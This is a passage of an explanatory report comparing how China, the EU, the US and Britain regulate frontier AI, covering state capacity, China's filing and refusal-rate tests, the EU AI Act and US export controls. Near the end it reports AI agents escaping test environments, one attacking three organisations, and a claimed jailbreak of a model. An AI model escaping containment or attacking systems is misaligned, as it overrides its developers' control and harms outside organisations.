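# How political scientists explain the regulation of frontier AI in China and the West

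## What political scientists ask about the regulation of frontier AI

Frontier AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Governments regulate these systems differently, and political scientists disagree about why. The question belongs to comparative politics, which compares countries to explain why they act differently. Scholars in this field have long asked the same question about the regulation of pollution, banking and medicines, and frontier AI is a new and rather awkward case for them.

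Suppose three companies each finish a powerful model in the same week of late 2026 and want to sell access to it. The company in Beijing must first complete filing, the registration and testing that Chinese regulators require before a generative AI service opens to the public. The company in Paris needs no prior approval, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on it, with additional duties if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The company in San Francisco faces no comprehensive federal AI law. It may give the government an early look at its model under a voluntary framework of June 2026, and if the company is large enough, a California law, S.B. 53, requires it to publish its plan for preventing catastrophic harm. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American and European rules.

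Whether a country is authoritarian or democratic explains little about how tightly its government controls frontier AI. Two of the three companies work in democracies, yet their obligations differ a great deal. The US federal government also intervenes at times. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. In China, mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks take part in repeated rounds of drafting, according to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, although from abroad the rules look like plain commands from the centre.

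The differences may also be smaller than they look. CSIS compared nine texts, including six American state bills and the European code of practice for general-purpose models, and found the same four demands in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The texts differ in which models and harms they cover. None of the nine is a Chinese rule, so the comparison is evidence of agreement between California, New York and the EU, but not of agreement between them and China.

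### Who builds frontier AI

Few companies can build a frontier model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three real contenders in the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, has found gaps close to that average. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's June model performed about as well overall as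 one that OpenAI had released the previous December. A gap of about half a year is therefore a fair estimate for late 2026, but it rests on tests from the spring and summer, and the frontier has advanced since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November on Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks. They also report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

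### State capacity, regulatory style and regulatory competition

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It requires information, skilled staff, money, and authority over whoever the government wants to regulate. A state can be "strong" or "weak" in at least two kinds of power, which the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, but has trouble finding her victim once he is out of sight. A modern tax office can't order executions, but it has the infrastructural power to assess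 people's incomes and collect tax before the money reaches them.

Because the two powers vary independently, Mann got four types of state from them, each an ideal type that real states only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

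Even if China belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, its government may not be able to make AI companies do whatever it likes, because a government that can give orders can't necessarily find out whether anyone obeyed them. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which he placed in that corner, probably gave up some reach into society in exchange for their powers of command. He noted that neither mobilised its people in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did.

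For a frontier model, despotic power would be the ability to forbid its release immediately, and infrastructural power would include knowing what the model can do. Getting that knowledge takes a lot of work. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI's staff downloaded the model, ran it on their own cloud servers and gave it, among other things, tests that they had written and kept private. For comparison, they ran versions of three American models that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. CAISI is not a licensing authority. It works with developers under agreements, which CSIS notes five of the largest American developers had signed by mid-2026. The American state therefore has a fair amount of infrastructural power over frontier AI but, in this arrangement at least, hardly any despotic power.

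*Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later essay on Mann's concepts, points out that the channels through which a state reaches companies also let companies contest what the state does, and that in wartime infrastructural power can serve despotic ends. Material resources matter too. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a government with large public computing facilities can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported chips and foreign cloud providers faces tighter limits. They add that these conditions show which commitments are feasible but do not settle whether the regulation is any good.

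Capacity is what a state is able to do. Regulatory style is a country's usual way of making and enforcing rules, such as by negotiation, litigation or administrative order. In the 1970s, for example, British air pollution inspectors agreed with factory managers on the "best practicable means" of reducing emissions and seldom prosecuted. In the United States, Congress wrote deadlines into the Clean Air Act of 1970, and regulators, companies and environmental groups fought over the details in court. The factories were similar and both governments wanted cleaner air, but their officials were used to dealing with business in different ways.

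Regulatory competition occurs between countries, whereas the previous two concepts concern what happens within one. Governments change their rules in response to other governments' rules, to attract firms or to avoid falling behind. American states have competed in this way over company law. In the late nineteenth century, New Jersey loosened its rules for corporations and collected fees from the firms that registered there. Delaware passed a similar law in 1899, and when New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, firms moved their registrations to Delaware.

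Outside pressure can also make rules stricter. After the EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016, companies elsewhere complied with it because they wanted European customers, and some governments with little regulatory capacity incorporated EU law into their own. Scholars call this the "Brussels Effect". Chun and colleagues describe both responses and report speculation in 2024 that the AI Act would have the same influence. Whether it does depends on how much developers need the European market, and a frontier company with customers everywhere else may be better able to stay out than an online retailer was under the GDPR.

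### Why the comparison is hard

The most obvious problem is that China, the EU, the United States and Britain are too few cases for statistical analysis, and they differ in nearly every respect. China has a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the ministries and overlap with them. It also often regulates by administrative order, trails in AI capability, and has a fraction of America's computing power. Any of these might explain its rules. Adding countries only partly solves this. Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions, chosen for their variety, and acknowledge that they are not a representative sample.

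A partial remedy is to compare a country with its own recent past. The Trump administration had campaigned against AI regulation for over a year. Then in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. In June it settled for the voluntary framework. America's legal traditions did not change between March and June, and its civil service can't have changed much, so neither explains the change in policy by itself. A frightening new capability might explain it, as might fear of a rival getting hold of that capability, but a single episode isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

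Regulation also changes so quickly that a comparison can be out of date on the day it appears. A paper by Chun and colleagues, dated October 2024, describes S.B. 1047, a strict Californian bill, as awaiting the governor's signature, though the governor had vetoed it in September. The paper also bases much of its account of federal policy on an executive order that the next president revoked in January 2025. Anyone who writes on the subject runs the same risk. Prabhakar and colleagues deal with it by fixing a cutoff date, 15 August 2026, and recording which version of each document they scored.

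Any theory of competition also needs to establish who is ahead and by how much, and the answer changes as the technology does. On Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". Yet in April CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 suggest that both findings can be true, because the models score similarly on easy or familiar tests and further apart on hard new ones. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model got 91.4% right and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1% respectively.

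The same disagreement arose in July over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the model's high place on Arena as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed, while *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. The harder tests are probably the better guide for regulation, since the rules are mostly about dangerous capabilities. But politicians read headlines too, and a government that believes it is losing may well loosen its rules, whatever the tests show.

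Political scientists also ask how law differs from practice. Voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute yet carry no penalty, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to rules not yet written. They score what a country's policies provide "on paper" and do not estimate enforcement. That limit is sensible, but it means that a country with an idle regulator could score well. Conversely, someone who read only federal statutes would underestimate how many American models go through government testing before release.

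AI rulemaking is especially hard to observe in China. In California, researchers can trace a single clause through successive versions of a bill. CSIS documents that the duty to hire an outside evaluator was missing from the first version of S.B. 53, was added in July 2025, and was removed from the final text. In Europe, President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions that would help Mistral, the French developer, though plenty of lobbying in Brussels was covert, so the contrast with China is one of degree. Chinese ministries publish drafts and final rules but mostly argue with one another in private. Outsiders have to infer those arguments from changes between drafts, the list of agencies that signed, and interviews. When a final rule is milder than its draft, the industry's allies in government may have won, the leadership may have changed its priorities, or the drafters may have deliberately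 asked for too much. These explanations support different theories, but the published documents would look much the same under each.

### Four explanations and four disputes

Political scientists offer four main explanations. Some point to national traditions, arguing that states regulate a new technology according to habits they formed with older ones. Others hold that state capacity matters more than the text of the law, because a government can carry out a rule only if it has the information, staff and authority to do so. Specialists on China often trace its rules to bargaining among ministries and local governments, and to political cycles in which the leadership tightens control and then relaxes it. Scholars of international rivalry argue that competition limits regulation, since no government will keep rules that it expects to make it fall behind a competitor.

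The explanations can all be partly right, but they imply different answers to four disputed questions. Do China's rules constrain its AI companies, or do the companies comply only where they have to change little? Do those rules cover catastrophic risks, such as mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it, or do they mainly restrict speech? Does regulation make a country lose its lead in AI, and does rivalry in turn weaken regulation? Can governments that see each other as rivals regulate frontier AI together?

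## How China makes and enforces its AI rules

Since 2021, China's existing agencies have written AI rules for one technology at a time, and an AI company answers to several of these agencies at once. China has no AI statute and no agency that deals only with AI.

### The regulators

The most important agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Legal 500's legal guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the CAC led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, runs the filing procedures and coordinates enforcement against online services.

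The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has two names, and both appear at the foot of its notice of newly filed AI services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Under its usual name, it is a state regulator with the rank of a ministry, and it can issue rules and penalise companies. As the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it is the staff of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads. Chinese ministries are formally equal, so the industry ministry and the police ministry can't give each other orders. Party bodies outrank them both, which gives the CAC an advantage over its peers, because an official who works for Xi's commission can convene the ministries more easily than ministerial rank alone would allow. The arrangement disadvantages companies, which can in principle sue a state agency over a decision but have no way under Chinese administrative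 law to sue a party office.

Five other bodies of ministerial rank share the work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, supports AI infrastructure and has co-signed the CAC's latest documents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps regulate it. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy. The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled fraud and deepfake crimes, often together with the CAC. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection. In 2026 it publicised cases against businesses that had exploited DeepSeek's name or advertised a "ChatGPT Chinese Version".

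The market regulator also oversees technical standards, which contain much of the detail of Chinese AI regulation. Its Standardisation Administration issues national standards, and a technical committee, TC260, drafts those on cybersecurity and AI safety. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how companies and researchers help to shape these standards. By the regulator's own count, reported in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), it has also led work on 78 international standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

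The State Council, China's cabinet, oversees the ministries and formally answers to the National People's Congress, the legislature. The Congress's Standing Committee meets about every two months, passes most laws and can dismiss ministers. On 6 November 2026 it removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In practice the party leadership settles important bills and appointments beforehand. The Supreme People's Court answers to the legislature and cannot strike down its laws, so no Chinese court could overturn an AI statute the way American courts sometimes overturn laws.

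Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thought the CAC's leading role might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, the area it knows best. This has only partly happened. The industry ministry and nine other departments issued the ethics review rules that took effect in March 2026, and NDRC officials now announce the government's plans for an AI law. But the CAC is still listed first among the agencies that issued the 2026 documents on AI companions and agents.

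### From statute to guideline

These bodies issue instruments of very different legal weight.

| Instrument | Issued by | AI example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding; can carry heavy penalties |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | None devoted to AI | Binding |
| Departmental rule ("provisions", "measures") | The CAC and ministries | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding; light penalties unless a law provides heavier ones |
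| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Format of labels on AI content | Binding |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Safety requirements for generative AI | Not binding, but regulators refer to it |
| Opinions and guidelines | The CAC and ministries | Opinions on agents, 2026 | Policy only |

An agency puts "interim" in a rule's title when it expects to revise the rule. Interim rules are as binding as other rules and can last a long time. The interim measures on generative AI, for example, have been in force since August 2023.

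Most AI rules are departmental rules, partly because these are faster to make than statutes. The CAC released its draft rule on AI companions on 27 December 2025 and the final version fifteen weeks later, on 10 April 2026. A statute needs agreement across the government and then, usually, three readings in the Standing Committee. Officials describe their method as "small, fast, flexible", and Sheehan thinks the slogan fits because each rule covers a narrow problem, reuses tools from earlier rules, and leaves details to standards that officials can change later. He also thinks regulators learned their job through this method. Their understanding of the technology was crude when they first met companies about algorithms in 2022, but it improved over years of such meetings.

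Zhi Zhenfeng, a law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave further reasons in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview on AI legislation. He argued that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them might end up with only vague principles, and that court cases and local experiments would give the drafters of a later law something to work from. Yet Zhi wanted lawmakers to move the method's central tools (filing, transparency and security assessment) out of departmental rules and into a higher form of law, so that they would carry more authority and work better. Without a statute or State Council regulation behind them, departmental rules can provide for little more than warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

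### The rules in order

The first rule, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which determine what appears in news feeds, video apps and search results. Sheehan traces it to 2017, when the party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms selected what their users read. The rule requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. While drafting it, officials added remedies for other complaints, such as unfair price discrimination and work schedules that endangered delivery riders. It also gives users the right to switch off personalised recommendations.

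The algorithm registry has been the most durable part of the 2022 rule. A developer whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how it trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's security. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, so translations of the same document vary.) The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the entry. Later rules required developers of other kinds of AI to use the same registry.

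The second rule covers "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, audio and video. Tencent had promoted the term to replace "deepfake", which was bad for business. The CAC and two ministries completed the rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect in January 2023. Providers must label synthetic content that might mislead the public, check users' real names, and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the duty to file extends to companies that only supply the underlying technology.

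The deep synthesis rule already formally covered most chatbots, but the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023. The draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that probably no chatbot could meet. The final version, in force since August 2023, is much milder. It requires providers to use lawful training data, protect personal information, prevent illegal or discriminatory output, handle complaints and protect minors. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete filing before launch.

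The labelling rule, in force since 1 September 2025, requires AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a label in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard sets the format. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the metadata label and tell users that the content is AI-generated. Officials can therefore also hold the platform responsible when the company that generated the content fails to label it, though anyone who knows how can strip the metadata from a file.

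Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 made AI a subject of its own in a national statute for the first time. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for companies. According to Legal 500, the article's value is that it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. This partly answers Zhi's complaint about legal weight.

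The ethics rules of March 2026 apply earlier in AI development than the rules on public services do. Universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI must set up an internal ethics committee. Outside experts must also review three kinds of project: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk. In April the industry ministry began piloting the ethics reviews in ten provinces and cities.

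The newest binding rule covers human-like interactive services, which are mostly AI companions. The CAC issued it jointly with the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator, and it took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They may not encourage emotional dependence or offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to serve a child under 14. When a user shows signs of extreme distress, the provider must step in and, if necessary, call the user's emergency contact. It must also send the provincial CAC office a safety assessment after a major technical change, or once it reaches a certain size, such as a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

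The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft of this rule a significant expansion because it protects users' mental health, while earlier rules had mostly protected the state's control of information. Carnegie also said the rule's importance would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots. The final version covers services that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, and it excludes customer-service bots and learning assistants. Its reach looks modest so far, since the CAC described only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 as human-like.

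China has no binding rule specifically for AI agents yet. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published non-binding opinions that sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. An agent might need authorisation to buy a train ticket, for instance, but not to compare fares. The opinions also call for technical limits on what agents do and for records that let investigators trace important actions. Existing binding rules still apply to whatever an agent writes or recommends, but Legal 500 considers them a poor fit for the risks particular to agents, such as users losing control and uncertainty over who is liable when that happens.

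### What the courts add

Chinese courts have used general law, not the filing rules, to decide who pays when a chatbot harms someone. The lawyer Ivy Liang describes a case in which a user asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and got a wrong campus address. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the address, generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026.

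The court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, so someone who sues over it has to show fault. A manufacturer, by contrast, can owe damages for a defective product even if it took every care. A chatbot company is at fault if it fails to take reasonable steps to make answers accurate, correct errors and warn users about the system's limits. The court also held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, since an AI system has no legal personality. The test does not always favour companies. In another case, over false statements in AI search results, the court ruled that a model's tendency to invent things is no defence against a defamation claim.

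Until 2026 such principles came from individual courts, which did not always agree. On 7 September that year the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion to guide them. It covers fault, the liability of platforms and what each side has to prove, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Under the opinion, a company infringes a person's rights if it uses their likeness without consent to generate a recognisable avatar, or if it trains a model on their voice without permission and produces a recognisable copy, as Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports. The opinion also covers algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving self-driving cars.

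The court left open whether training on copyrighted works is an infringement and whether anyone can own the copyright in AI output, both questions with a lot of money at stake. On ownership, the Beijing Internet Court had recognised copyright where the user made enough creative choices, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai had denied it where they found too little human contribution. The opinion draws on the Civil Code and other existing laws. It sets out how judges should settle claims after someone has suffered harm, but it gives no official the power to stop a release, which in China comes mainly from filing.

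### Taking a chatbot through filing

If the Beijing company has built a general-purpose chatbot and wants to open it to the public, it must first work out whether it has to file. The duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so it almost certainly covers a chatbot that will discuss the news with millions of users. A company that connects its app to someone else's filed model only has to register with the local CAC office.

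The company then prepares its evidence using a recommended standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which replaced a TC260 document from February 2024. The market regulator issued the standard in April 2025, but TC260 did not post it on its website until the end of June. The standard took effect in November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has noted that China's standards-setters have recently become less transparent.

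The standard's first requirements cover the training data. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, staff check 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand. Software checks a further 10% of the data, and more than 98% of that sample has to pass.

The company then builds a bank of test questions covering 31 categories of risk, from age discrimination to incitement to subvert state power. It puts 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers. That failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about politics, but it would be a loose standard for instructions on making a weapon.

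Two further tests measure how often the model refuses questions. In the first, the company samples 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them, or 285. In the second, the model is given 300 legitimate questions and may refuse at most 5%, or 15. The second test exists to catch developers who pass the first by training the model to refuse anything sensitive. Such a model would be of little use to, say, a student asking about Chinese history.

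The company applies through its local CAC office, and filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it. Regulators help design the test procedures and review the results. Sheehan writes that in the early days some companies waited several months for an answer, and others switched from chatbots to industrial uses of AI after seeing the requirements. He finds the process much more streamlined now, after years of contact between companies and regulators.

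Once the chatbot is open to the public, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. Under the standard, it also updates its list of forbidden keywords every week and keeps testing with the question bank. It is less clear what happens when the company changes the model. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists changed filing details for only one service. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably do not lead to a published change in the filing. The CAC uses periodic enforcement campaigns, such as one in April 2026, to look for services that never filed, and since June it has also taken complaints from the public.

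The number of filed services has grown quickly. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the 2024 figures are calculated by subtraction, and the latest come from the CAC.

| Cumulative total | Services filed with the national CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
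| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. The 1,245 total includes services that are not frontier models. In the latest batch alone, four were AI companions or assistants that run on a phone. The totals also can't show how strict the CAC is, because its notices list only the services that completed filing, not those that failed, withdrew or are still waiting. CSET doubts that companies in a hurry to release new models will follow the standards closely.

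Companies need to file AI only if they offer it to the public in China, however capable the model is. The 2023 measures do not apply to research and development that the public can't use. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* points out that the draft rule on AI companions also exempted companies' in-house use and products for customers overseas. A modest chatbot for the general public has to go through the whole filing procedure, while a company could train the most powerful model in the country and use it for its own research without filing it, although the ethics rules might still require a review.

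### The unfinished AI law

A comprehensive AI law could change what triggers regulation and which body regulates. Scholars have drafted several versions. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator, put special duties on developers of foundation models, and require licences for high-risk activities. A draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would regulate according to risk and strengthen oversight of advanced systems. Neither has legal force, and the government had not published its own draft by late 2026.

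The official plans for AI legislation are less definite than the speeches about them. On 11 May 2026 the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, with a promise in the preface to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, the plan names 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and another 28 in preparation. These include laws on pharmacists and blood donation but none on AI, although a catch-all clause for urgent projects would allow one to be added. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, lists AI legislation only as a preparatory item. The bodies concerned should do research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

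The NDRC's spokesman said on 31 July that the government would speed up work on the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's high-technology department, repeated the promise and added that China would write safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported Wang's remarks, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The Standing Committee ended its session on 6 November, having passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but not on AI.

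Legal 500 expects the law to move forward, and the NDRC's statements make that likely. But China probably won't have an AI law before the second half of 2027, despite talk of accelerating it. Lawmakers have yet to see an official bill, which would then usually need three readings.

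## How the European Union, the United States and Britain oversee frontier models

The European Union already has a comprehensive AI law, while China is still drafting one. The United States relies on state laws and on bargains between the White House and a few companies. Britain has a government institute that tests models well but has no power over them.

### The European Union

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of them concern uses of AI. For instance, a company that sells software for screening job applicants has duties because hiring is a high-risk use, whichever model the software runs on. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these have applied since August 2025.

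A developer's duties depend mainly on how much computation it used to train the model. According to CSIS, a developer that used at least 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can put a smaller model in the same category if it considers the model dangerous enough. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed about 18 models above the higher threshold. The true number is probably larger, since many developers no longer publish enough information for others to estimate how much computation they used.

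The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the higher threshold or will cross it, which may happen during training. The developer doesn't need permission to continue training or to release the model.

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the code must bring in outside evaluators unless the new model closely resembles a safe existing one or they can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15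 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets them.

The AI Office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on them. If a German firm builds a hiring tool on the Paris company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool. If the Paris company also makes the tool, the AI Office supervises both.

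The German authority may have to wait, because Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment to the Act, delayed several of the duties on high-risk uses, which include risk management and human oversight. The Commission's original proposal, meant to lighten the burden on companies, would have moved the deadline for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The timetable for the duties on frontier models did not change. The EU therefore supervises frontier models, which were added to the Act late, before it supervises many of the uses that legislators first had in mind.

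The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

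The first enforcement case may come from two accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

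The Commission may not be able to act. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, when Constantin (2026) described the inquiry in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the sceptical lawyers are right, European oversight, like China's filing system, does not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

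### The United States

Because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, federal officials work through executive orders, agreements with companies, and powers that Congress created for other purposes.

President Trump signed the main order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency, to help develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Sheehan and others describe this as 30 days before public release, but the government could get access earlier than that, because partners such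 as power companies and banks would receive the model before the public. An earlier draft, which Trump cancelled hours before the signing ceremony, had allowed 90 days.

The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. It covers only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens would not qualify on that ground.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more companies, including Meta and Nvidia, discussed it at the White House on 4 August, and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Filing in China is a heavier burden, but start-ups there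 can read the standard they have to meet.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for more than hacking under its own agreements with developers. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, his administration forced two Anthropic models offline. Another company had claimed that it could "jailbreak" one of them, Mythos 5, by getting round its safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause its latest releases but failed to persuade it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that placed Mythos 5 and a related, more restricted model,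 Fable 5, under export controls.

The controls shut out foreigners even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the controls in court, because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual court review of agency decisions. Later in June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June it relaxed the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

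Two days before the letter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes. He wanted the tests to cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as hacking.

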